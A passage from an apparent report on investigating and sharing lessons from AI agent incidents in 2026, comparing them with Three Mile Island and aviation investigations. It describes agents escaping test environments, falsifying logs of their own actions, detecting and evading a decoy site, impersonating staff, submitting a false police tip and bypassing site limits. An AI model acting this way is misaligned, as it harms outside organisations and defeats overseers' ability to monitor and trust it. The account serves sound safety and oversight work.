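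The method is quick, and it's better than stopping at the first answer. But it follows only one line of questioning, which the investigator chooses at every step. The investigator could also have asked why the server accepted the login, why no alarm went off, or why the agent used a password that nobody had given it.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, designed a broader method called CAST, for Causal Analysis based on System Theory. She treats safety as a problem of control, so an accident means that the people and machines meant to keep a system within safe limits failed to do so. The analyst gathers the facts and draws the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what information that part sends back. For each part of the structure, the analyst works out what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed right at the time. The analyst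 then looks for flaws that affect the whole structure, such as commercial pressure or changes that nobody reviewed, and finally recommends improvements.

In the password case, this would involve the security team, which may have believed that test machines couldn't reach the server, and the manager, who set the launch date without knowing that the safety checks took a week. The report would still cover the engineer's haste, along with what caused it.

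The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, took a similarly broad view of an incident in July 2026, when agents it was testing took unsanctioned actions against real people. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI named five possible contributing factors. For example, AISI had disabled some safeguards and given the agents internet access on purpose, and had not told them explicitly what they were forbidden to do online. AISI's *Incident Report* calls these conditions "deliberately permissive". In October, AISI (2026) followed up with a study of the part Anthropic's model played in the incident, but insisted that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. AISI seems right to put the environment first, because it controls the environment but can't retrain the model.

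CAST takes longer than the Five Whys, two analysts may draw different control structures, and it can produce more recommendations than an organisation can carry out. If everybody contributed a little to an incident, each person may also leave it to someone else to fix the problem. A company could sensibly use a quick method for routine near misses and save CAST for those that could have led to something much worse.

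### The records an AI investigation needs

Airliners carry flight recorders because investigators worked out long ago what they needed to know. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) try to work out what investigators need to know about incidents involving AI agents, starting from the possible causes. Some causes lie in how the developer built the system, including its training data. Others lie in the context, as when an attacker hides instructions in an email that the agent reads. A third group is cognitive, such as the agent misunderstanding what the user wanted.

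To tell these apart, an investigator needs the activity logs, including the user's instructions, the agent's actions and its chain of thought. She also needs the system's documentation, details of the tools the agent could use and, preferably, access to the system itself. If the log contains the hidden instructions, for example, she can suspect the context. If the agent's reasoning shows that it misread a harmless request, the cause is more likely to be cognitive.

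Public incident databases rarely contain any of this, since most of it is private. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, works as an outsider without this information in its *Incident Investigations*, which describe agents behaving oddly on the public internet. One case from October 2026 involved what may have been agents searching five archives of old newspapers. Transluce could describe what the agents seemed to be doing, but it listed the model and its operator as unknown and couldn't ask anyone why.

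Investigators also need a copy of the records that the agents can't alter. In the OpenAI incident, agents faked the record of some of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR's team evaluated. The fakes the team found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a more capable agent's might be harder to detect. A developer should therefore keep its logs somewhere the agents can't reach, and compare them with the logs of any system the agents contacted.

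### The Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI episode

In October 2026 an evaluation company called Trajectory Labs was testing how frontier agents behave under pressure. According to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), the company gave the agents an impossible task and told them never to stop or give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks, for answers that did not exist. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff. The agents did not reach any private data.

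Both organisations published accounts on 13 November, although no regulator had asked them to. Trajectory described its own failures, including a gap in supervision when a manager went on medical leave. The table applies the test above to the main suspected causes.

| Suspected cause | Would the outcome have changed without it? | Possible corrective action |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible task and an order never to give up | Probably, but the test may have needed both | Run such tests only in a closed environment |
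| A route to Epoch's live website | Almost certainly | Block the route, then have someone try to get through |
| The gap in supervision | Quite possibly, since a supervisor could have ended the run at the first contact | Name a deputy, and stop testing if there isn't one |
| No consent from Epoch | Perhaps, since Epoch could have refused or watched for the agents | Ask the owner before any test that could touch a real site |

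The agents' route to the live site matters more than the manager's absence, though the absence is the most tempting root cause because it makes the best story. People fall ill all the time, and a test that becomes unsafe when one of them does was already badly organised. Trajectory tried to deal with the route by redirecting the agents to a local copy of the site, but twice they worked out that it was a copy and went back to the real one. The redirection depended on the agents not noticing or not minding, which is a poor safeguard in a test of whether agents misbehave.

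Epoch proposed three minimum standards for the companies that run such evaluations: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. Monitoring would probably have helped most in this case. Consent is right in principle, but testers can only seek it from sites they expect the agents to visit, and agents also visit others. None of the three would by itself have closed the route to Epoch's site, so containment should be a fourth standard.

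Neely argues that the organisations were open in this case because each was certain the other would publish. That may be so, but that pressure exists only when the victim notices what happened and can complain publicly.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

The closest thing AI has had to an outside accident investigation followed the Hugging Face break-in. Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research, worked on it with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there between 29 July and 16 August 2026.

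OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. METR also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

Their findings change the explanation of the incident. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on another company. Many had started looking for ways to cheat because the benchmark's designers had unintentionally set them impossible tasks. The designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be exploited in the required way. The agents had quickly found a way to produce the right answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. Those that joined the attack did so largely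 to understand this check, which, as far as Greenblatt and the METR team could tell, OpenAI had never built.

The team was candid about gaps in its evidence. OpenAI chose the first batch of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which would tend to leave out agents that had used the board but stayed away from the attack. After the team objected that the set was incomplete, OpenAI provided a much broader one. Three people couldn't read over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that the team took some time to catch, including one that made a plainly malicious act look much more innocent than it was. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they couldn't rule this out.

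The largest limitation was the scope. OpenAI set the dates, and the scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned repairs. One researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to cooperate with each other in some situations, which could explain a lot but was also out of scope. In Leveson's terms, the team examined the bottom of the control structure closely and left out most of the people above it. Its seven questions were about what the agents did and why, leaving OpenAI to explain why staff had let the tests continue. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but validating findings is a narrower role than deciding what to investigate.

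OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the team's private report, and removed some information about how the main model was trained and used. The team stated that, apart from redactions noted in the text, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. Other investigators should include the same kind of statement. But other developers would want to know how the model was trained so that they could avoid building one like it.

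In perhaps the most revealing passage, a footnote, the investigators write that they knew a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected "judgment calls" they made during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. NTSB investigators don't face this pressure, because they don't need Boeing's invitation to investigate a crash.

### How independent embedded assessors are

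METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, with independent researchers doing the work or at least reviewing it. The companies have since given outsiders access for longer periods. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff now have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

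OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo tests models for deception, and Goodfire studies their inner workings. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| | How it gets evidence | What the company can do to the report | Legal right to be there |
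|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Subpoena if necessary | Comment on the facts and make submissions | Yes |
| METR at OpenAI, August | Data that OpenAI supplied, on request | Redact anything not public | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Access much like an employee's | Require narrow redactions | No |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Access within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information, ask for delays | No |

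Under these terms, the assessors are largely free to draw their own conclusions but have less control over what they see. Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks like the strongest of the three AI cases, because someone with an employee's access can find things that nobody thought to put in a dataset. But no law requires any of these companies to keep giving the assessors access.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the METR staff's position sound more secure than it is, since a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. It fits better in another way, because examiners who spend years inside a bank may come to see things as the bank does. Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had stationed at Goldman Sachs as an examiner, made secret recordings in which her colleagues seemed very reluctant to press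 the bank. Journalists published the recordings in 2014. METR's footnote suggests that AI assessors already feel some of this pressure, and they have no statute to rely on.

Assessors also depend on staff who will talk to them. Whatever OpenAI's real reason for dismissing Tomek Korbak, an engineer who has read his account of it may hesitate to approach an assessor informally.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of the *Brief independent investigation* objected to OpenAI taking credit for independence on such restrictive terms, and wanted "NTSB-level access" with a neutral party holding editorial control. That is a reasonable demand for an incident that seriously harms outsiders. For everyday learning, embedded assessors have an advantage over the NTSB because they are present before anything goes wrong. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also examined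 the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so METR's staff can sometimes tell whether a problem is specific to one company.

The two jobs should probably belong to different people, however. If METR's staff are inside a company when its agents escape, a proper investigation has to establish what they saw and whether they raised it, so someone else has to run it. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation for much the same reason. In the meantime, the companies could easily make the existing arrangements more credible by letting assessors publish a list of the requests that the company refused, even if the reasons stay confidential, and by putting a fixed limit on any delay.

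## Sharing lessons between competitors

An investigation inside one company helps other companies only if someone shares the findings. The US nuclear industry learned this in 1979, when the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania repeated an event that another plant had survived 18 months earlier.

### From Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the flow of water that carries heat away from its reactor. The water inside the reactor expanded, and a relief valve opened to release pressure and stuck open. According to records of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, the pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes. At low pressure the water began to boil, and steam pushed some of it up into the pressuriser, a tank beneath the valve. The tank's gauge rose, so the operators thought the reactor had too much water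 and shut off the emergency pumps, when the reactor was actually losing water.

Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor, worked out what was happening after about 20 minutes. He was also lucky that the reactor was running at only 9.5 per cent of full power. Three Mile Island had the same make of reactor and was running at nearly full power on 28 March 1979, when a relief valve stuck there too. The operators shut off the pumps, and part of the core melted. In *TMI operators did what they were trained to do*, Derivan (2014) remembers following the news and wondering, "Why didn't they know?"

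Failures at both the manufacturer and the plant had kept the warning from getting through. Babcock & Wilcox, which made both reactors, had not told its customers that relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants it built. Thirteen months before the accident, one of its senior engineers warned that operators needed clearer instructions, but nobody followed up. At Three Mile Island, the analysts who screened reports from other plants had no nuclear background, and a report could take months to reach the right person. The training department held one two-hour class a year on events at other plants.

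Derivan argues that the report might not have helped even if it had arrived. Operators at both plants had learned to shut off the pumps when the gauge rose, and could fail an exam if they didn't. This was correct for most leaks but wrong for one at the top of the pressuriser, where the gauge can rise while the reactor empties. Davis-Besse's report to the NRC didn't call the shut-off a mistake, because its main author had been in the control room and thought it was right. Derivan has a personal stake in this argument, since his own crew shut off the pumps. But about a dozen operators at two plants did the same, which is hard to explain as individual carelessness. A useful report therefore has to explain which belief was false, as well as what happened.

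### How the nuclear industry organised itself

By the end of 1979, the utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and were funding it themselves. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011) lists its main programmes as evaluations, training, analysis and assistance.

Every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other plants inspects each site for two weeks, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The plant's managers then have to explain in writing how they will fix the problems the team finds. INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 4, and doesn't publish the grades. Between inspections, it also collects data that a utility can use to compare its reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry, according to Place in ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy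 for industry growth* (2026).

INPO can't revoke a plant's licence, so it has to influence plants in other ways. A presentation by James Ellis, who once ran INPO, mentions blunt language, the involvement of chief executives, pressure from the rest of the industry, and insurance rates. The plants share a mutual insurer, so one badly run plant can cost all of them money. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

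Utilities accepted all this because they had seen how another company's accident could hurt them. Wallace counts 100 planned plants cancelled after Three Mile Island. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the industry oversees INPO and has also given it the authority to press individual members to change. The commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar arrangement for oil companies. In a passage quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission wrote that an industry's reputation ultimately depends on "its lowest-performing members".

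Much of the praise for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) comes from people who ran it or worked in the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its own rules after the Three Mile Island accident, so it is hard to tell how much of the later improvement INPO caused. Managers are frank with INPO's inspectors because the evaluations are secret, but that secrecy also prevents people who live near a plant from finding out its grade.

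AI has only fragments of this system.

| What INPO uses | Nearest thing in AI |
|---|---|
| Analysis of events from every plant | Some exchange of information between six companies, and a draft scheme for a wider one |
| Inspections by staff from other plants | Outside assessors at some companies, but no inspectors from rivals |
| Confidential grades | None |
| Organised pressure from other chief executives | None |
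| A shared insurer | None |

CISAC's *Self-Regulatory Lessons From the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* announced a later talk by Ellis, with the question of why the model can't be replicated in its subtitle. For AI, the main obstacle is competition. Most American utilities in 1979 had a regional monopoly, so an engineer from Ohio could spend two weeks at a plant in Pennsylvania without either company losing a customer. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would see things worth billions of dollars to OpenAI.

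Confidential grades would be easier for AI companies to copy than inspections by competitors, because no company would have to give a rival access. METR has already assessed internal models at four companies. It or another neutral assessor could grade each company's containment and monitoring against the same criteria and show the results to all the chief executives.

### Why companies hold back

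The simplest reason competitors don't share lessons is that the company that shares pays for it while its rivals benefit. Suppose that sharing a lesson costs a company $2 million in staff time and lost advantage, and saves each of four rivals $1 million. The group gains $2 million overall, but the company that shared loses $2 million. If all five companies share one lesson each, every company spends $2 million and saves $4 million. But a company that only listens while the other four share saves the same $4 million and spends nothing. So a sharing agreement works best if members have to contribute lessons to receive them.

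Removing names reduces the damage to a company's reputation from sharing an incident. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* omits the names from two cases shared anonymously by companies that took part in METR's February and March 2026 assessment. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so an insider can often guess who was involved from a description of the test.

Competition law is a second worry, because companies that discuss safety problems could slip into discussing prices or release dates, and a regulator might suspect them of it even if they hadn't. A neutral body can reduce this risk by collecting the reports itself and removing commercial details before passing them on. Delaying the reports also helps, because old plans are less useful to rivals.

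Neither remedy does much to protect companies from lawsuits. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, points out that a catalogue of AI incidents is a record of harm, which is what a plaintiff has to prove. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 other lawsuits pending. A company that shares a report with the names removed usually still has the original, which a court can order it to hand over. Criminal law is less of a threat. Fischer and Presta note that the main US hacking statute requires proof that somebody intended to gain access without permission, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted by itself.

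McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and generally favors disclosure, but he advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements that don't add to their liability. An engineer would then read "block outside connections from test machines" without learning what had gone wrong. That is enough for a simple repair, but at Davis-Besse the existing rule was the problem, and operators would have found it hard to believe a new rule without knowing the story behind it.

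The last fear is that a report will teach attackers. If a company explains exactly how its agent escaped a test environment, somebody can try the same route elsewhere before other developers have closed it. Staged release deals with this better than with any of the other problems, because it gives the details first to the people who need them for defence:

1. The company immediately tells any organisation whose systems the agent reached.
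2. Within days, it confidentially tells other developers that may have the same weakness.
3. Once they have had time to fix it, the company publishes an account without a working recipe for the attack.
4. Later, it publishes a fuller explanation and corrects whatever it first got wrong.

At the second step, the company has to know whom to tell. Longpre and Appel (2025) observe in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that researchers often report a flaw to one developer when it affects several, and many don't report it at all. They propose a central body that would pass a standard report to every affected company.

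The fourth step is easy to neglect, but Anthropic's incidents show why it matters. In July 2026, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misaligned models, because the models seemed to have mistaken real companies for part of an exercise. In September, after more work, it concluded that the models had favoured evidence that let them carry on and had been reckless in pursuing the task. When researchers edited the record of the worst case to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, still attacked. In a simulated version of that case, it took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. A developer that had read only the July account could have closed its internet connections without changing how it trained its models.

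### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The leading AI companies share safety information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) describes these as weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards); threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. Members may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or testing models. This limit and legal arrangements to comply with competition law are meant to stop members from using the exchange to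 gather commercial intelligence.

Outsiders know little about how much AI companies share through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, states that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this has supported their efforts to make models safer. It doesn't give the number of reports, the number of companies that contributed or an example of a fix. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published collection of jailbreaks would help attackers, but publishing the number of reports wouldn't endanger anybody.

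The agreement's scope is a bigger limitation. It deals mostly with attacks on models and with models' capabilities, and much less with companies' own mistakes. Companies have always found it easier to talk about attackers. The Future of Life Institute (2025) listed eight public reports on malicious uses of AI between February 2024 and October 2025, all of them OpenAI's. The message board that OpenAI staff saw in late May 2026 might have counted as a dangerous capability, since the Forum includes model autonomy among these. But the staff who responded to the July outage didn't know about the board, so probably nobody had told Google or Anthropic.

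The Forum's brief argues that near misses generally belong in voluntary channels like the Forum's, and that compulsory reporting should cover only events that meet a precise threshold. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a duty to report. The second point is sound, but the first would be more convincing if the Forum showed that its members share their near misses. The brief came out about two weeks before OpenAI staff saw the message board.

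### SAFE

In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a broader scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The alliance has more than 120 member organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Hugging Face helped write the draft a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

Members would have to report an AI system that accesses or exploits someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it isn't authorised. They would also report certain near misses and keep evidence such as prompts, records of the agent's actions, and the permissions it had. Under the draft, a model's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation may explain an incident but wouldn't excuse a member from reporting it. Anthropic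 would therefore have had to report its incidents under either of its explanations for them.

| Who hears | Deadline in the draft |
|---|---|
| Organisations affected | As soon as possible |
| Customers, after a credible exposure of data | 72 hours |
| SAFE, in a first confidential report | Four working days |
| The public, in a preliminary factual report where appropriate | 30 days |
| Follow-up on repairs | 90 days |

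These deadlines look achievable. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on Friday 24 July, so a report to SAFE would have been due on Thursday 30 July, the day Anthropic published a detailed account. The draft separates the first report from the later explanation, which should make companies less inclined to delay reporting until they understand everything.

SAFE is modelled on the US aviation reporting system but has no safe harbour, so companies have little reason to join. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But Cybersecurity Dive noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the most to report, weren't members of the alliance.

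CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* raises the problem that in the SAFE draft, governments are only observers and no public institution has NASA's role as a neutral recipient of reports. Gabriel Accascina, the pilot and former United Nations official who wrote it, once reported to NASA that he had strayed into restricted airspace after mishearing a controller. He wants reports to stay confidential but lessons to be public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions subject to review. The company involved could correct errors but wouldn't be the only judge of whether publication was safe. This seems right, because a company will be tempted to say that publishing its own failure is dangerous.

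A reader asked what SAFE could offer in place of the limited immunity that pilots get. Accascina answered that a common record is better than none, which is true but may not persuade a company's lawyers. As of early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

### What public databases can and can't collect

Anyone can read the AI Incident Database or submit an incident to it. McGregor began work on it in 2018, hoping companies and governments would add their own records. Eight years later, he writes that this hasn't happened as he hoped. The database therefore still depends largely on public reports, as does the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor.

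Both are therefore more useful for harms that people can see, such as deepfake fraud, than for failures inside a company. They also tend to make open companies look dangerous. METR's collection has the same problem. Of the 24 incidents it took from public sources, 21 came from the system cards Anthropic publishes about its new models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how badly its models behave.

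McGregor thinks governments should start by collecting reports of security incidents, because they already coordinate reports of software flaws and companies are used to that. Collecting evidence of harm is politically harder, since it can add to powerful companies' legal liability. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the kinds of AI incident and create a path towards federal reporting. Starting with security makes sense for escaped agents, which break into computers much as human hackers do, but it would do less for people who get dangerous medical advice from a chatbot.

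### The disclosures of July to October 2026

The events after the Hugging Face break-in give some evidence of what happens when a company does talk.

| When (2026) | Who disclosed | What | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its agents broke into Hugging Face | An internal alert, then a link to Hugging Face's announcement |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Three break-ins during tests | OpenAI's disclosure |
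| 4 August | UK AI Security Institute | Unauthorised actions on the live internet by Claude Mythos 5 | Not clear |
| Weeks after OpenAI | Meta | A model hacked real systems during a test | Not clear |
| September | Anthropic | A fourth incident, from January | Gathering files for METR |
| Mid-September | OpenAI | Six more incidents | A new framework for reporting misalignment |
| After nearly two months | Google | Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test | A question from *The Wall Street Journal* |

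Anthropic's search is the clearest case of one disclosure causing another. OpenAI had described agents reaching the internet from tests that should have been sealed, so Anthropic knew what to look for, and it urged other laboratories to search too. A company can search its own records for something that specific, which it can't do with a general warning about agents.

The other cases are weaker evidence. Meta may have searched because of OpenAI's disclosure, or it may already have known and found it easier to speak after another company had. Models had also become good enough at hacking for several companies to have similar accidents in the same few months. Google's delay suggests that a rival's disclosure isn't always enough to make a company disclose. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) covered OpenAI's second batch of disclosures, which at least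 shows that the company was still making them after its difficult summer.

How a company discloses an incident also seems to matter. The reader who replied to Accascina mentioned an earlier escape by ROME, an agent of the Chinese company Alibaba. A firewall caught it, and the team at first took it for an ordinary security problem. Alibaba described it briefly in a much longer research paper, and the press didn't report it for months. No comparable wave of searches followed. Other developers could have used that warning. OpenAI could also have used a warning about Anthropic's January incident, if Anthropic had noticed it at the time. The break-in at Hugging Face came about six months after the January incident, a third of the time between Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island.

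### Telling the people affected

When an AI agent breaks into an organisation's systems, that organisation needs to be told first. After the breach of the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI made the mistakes of waiting a month to report it and then writing to a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI had wanted to complete its internal investigation first, and later apologised for waiting.

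The victim needs to know which systems the agent reached and when, what it may have copied or changed, how to recognise its traffic, and whom to call. A company can usually put together most of that in a day or two without explaining why the agent did it, and the victim can then change its passwords while the investigation goes on. The victim may also have logs that the investigators lack, and it might delete them on a routine schedule if nobody asks it to keep them. Waiting can feel responsible because an early account may be wrong and cause needless alarm, but the company can mark what is uncertain.

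The inbox mistake was avoidable, because many governments have a cyber security agency that takes urgent reports, and developers could list these agencies in advance. Reaching a private company can be harder. Anthropic notified three organisations on 27 July, three days after finding the incidents, but had made contact with only two by its 30 July report.

Sometimes the developer doesn't know who all the victims are. In one of the Anthropic incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that Claude hadn't set out to attack, and Claude used that company's passwords to get further into its systems. Anthropic told the people who run the library, who are best placed to trace the downloads. If victims can't be traced this way, the developer has to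 publish a warning quickly, with enough detail for strangers to check their own machines.

### Who is left out

The existing channels suit large companies that run their own models. The developer of an open model, which anyone can download, can't see how people use it and so has little to report. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a June demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If a worm like that escaped, no single developer would have the logs. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that host models, build tools for agents and deploy agents.

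A dental practice that uses a booking agent is a small company with no safety team, and it probably hasn't heard of SAFE. If the agent starts emailing patients' records to the wrong people, the practice will most likely complain to whoever sold it the software, and the complaint may stop there. The seller is still the best place to start, because many customers may have the same fault. A contract could require the seller to pass serious complaints on to the developer, and the developer to tell its other customers.

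Members of the public don't take part in these exchanges and get little information. GovAI observes that people learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators. Members of the public can report what they see to the AI Incident Database, but the database has no power to make a developer reply. Developers could help by putting a report button in every product, numbering each report, and telling the sender what the developer found.

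## Telling whether an organisation is learning

Managers can't tell from a rise in incident reports alone whether the work has become more dangerous or staff have become more open. Suppose an AI company's agents have 1,000 near misses in a year and staff report 5 per cent of them, so managers receive 50 reports. The company then cuts its test machines off from the internet and stops punishing people who report. The next year, near misses fall by half to 500, but staff report 50 per cent of them, so managers receive 250 reports, five times as many as before.

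The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. If reports rise fivefold, the number of events has fallen only if the reported share rose more than fivefold. In the example the share rose tenfold, but a board member who sees only the two totals cannot know that. Managers can also cut reports from 250 back to 50 by frightening their staff, and a bonus for lowering the total would reward them for it.

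The number of reports also depends on the amount of work being done. *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) shows that reports to the US railways' near-miss programme fell by 64 per cent from 2019 to 2020. The pandemic had cut the number of trains, and many experienced staff had left. Managers therefore need a rate as well as a count. For Anthropic's July search, the figures in Fortune (2026) work out at about one break-in for every 47,000 test runs. The company could compare that rate with the rate from a later search, as long as it searched in the same way.

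### Better measures and how people can game them

| Measure | What it can reveal | How someone could game it | A check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from event to detection | Whether the organisation notices trouble | Never search old records, so the slowest cases stay out of the average | Stage harmless test events and count the ones nobody finds |
| Time from detection to notification | Whether bad news reaches the people it affects | Start the clock when a senior manager confirms the event | Start it at the first alert or message |
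| Share of reports that lead to a completed corrective action | Whether reports change anything | Count reminder emails as actions | Inspect a sample on site |
| Repeat events | Whether repairs work | File the repeat under a new name | Have an outsider decide what counts as a repeat |
| Reported near misses per harmful event | Whether people are open | Report trivia, or call a harm a near miss | Rank events by the worst they could have led to |
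| Share of reporters who hear back | Whether people have a reason to report again | Send automatic thank-you notes | Ask reporters what happened to their reports |

Average detection time can mislead even when nobody is cheating, because it includes only the events that somebody found. If a company finds ten events one day after they happen and misses ten others, its average is one day. If it later searches its files and finds the other ten, each 100 days after it happened, the average rises to about 50 days, even though the company has become better at learning. A board should welcome a rise like that after a search of old records.

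The ratio of reported near misses to harms is also easy to misread. In the opening example, suppose there is one harmful event for every 100 near misses, so there are ten harmful events in the first year and five in the second. Reported near misses per harmful event rise from 5 to 50, a tenfold increase that matches the rise in the reporting rate. Halving the danger does not change the ratio because it halves both numbers. The ratio therefore measures openness, provided that near misses turn into harm about as often as before. To judge the danger, managers need to count harms that are hard to hide, although a fall from ten to five could easily be luck.

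A high share of completed corrective actions may also be weak evidence of learning. Multer and colleagues sorted 232 actions that US railways had taken after near-miss reports. Administrative or organisational changes, such as a new procedure, made up 43.5 per cent, and 27.2 per cent were symbolic, such as signs. Only 15.5 per cent were engineering changes. A railway could therefore act on most of its reports without altering any equipment. Only one railway had a formal process for recording and following up its corrective actions, so the others could hardly have calculated the share they had completed.

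Trust in a reporting system is harder to measure, but one clue is how many workers respond to follow-up calls. When a railway worker's report lacks detail, an analyst at NASA, which receives the reports, phones the worker to ask for more. About 50 to 60 per cent respond. The teams that review the reports think some of the rest don't trust the promise of confidentiality, while others don't answer calls from unknown numbers. A falling response rate would be a reason to ask workers why they aren't responding.

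### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms.

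| Interval | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Event to detection | 18 July to 28 September | 72 |
| Detection to notification | 28 September to 7 October | 9 |
| Event to notification | 18 July to 7 October | 81 |

Nearly 90 per cent of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. The nine days after that are harder to excuse. In July, Anthropic took three days to notify the organisations its models had broken into. The autumn cases were less severe and involved several government agencies, which may explain the slower pace, but detectives would still want to know quickly that a witness in a murder case did not exist.

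CP24's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026) reports that the police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The tip seems to have done no harm, but Anthropic can't take credit for that. A company that measured only harm would not have recorded the incident.

*Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications on a real government website, one in May and 19 in August. If Anthropic had noticed the May application and fixed the cause, it could have prevented the other 19. These repeats point to poor detection rather than a failed repair, because Anthropic had not yet attempted one.

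*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. An inspector can check this by trying to open a website from inside a test. However, the change may not affect staff use of Claude for their own work, where some of the actions described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) happened. Anthropic sorted the actions into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting round a fee or access token, and using link shorteners to evade limits on fetching web pages. If Anthropic keeps using these categories, outsiders can see which kinds recur.

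### Does a better safety climate prevent accidents?

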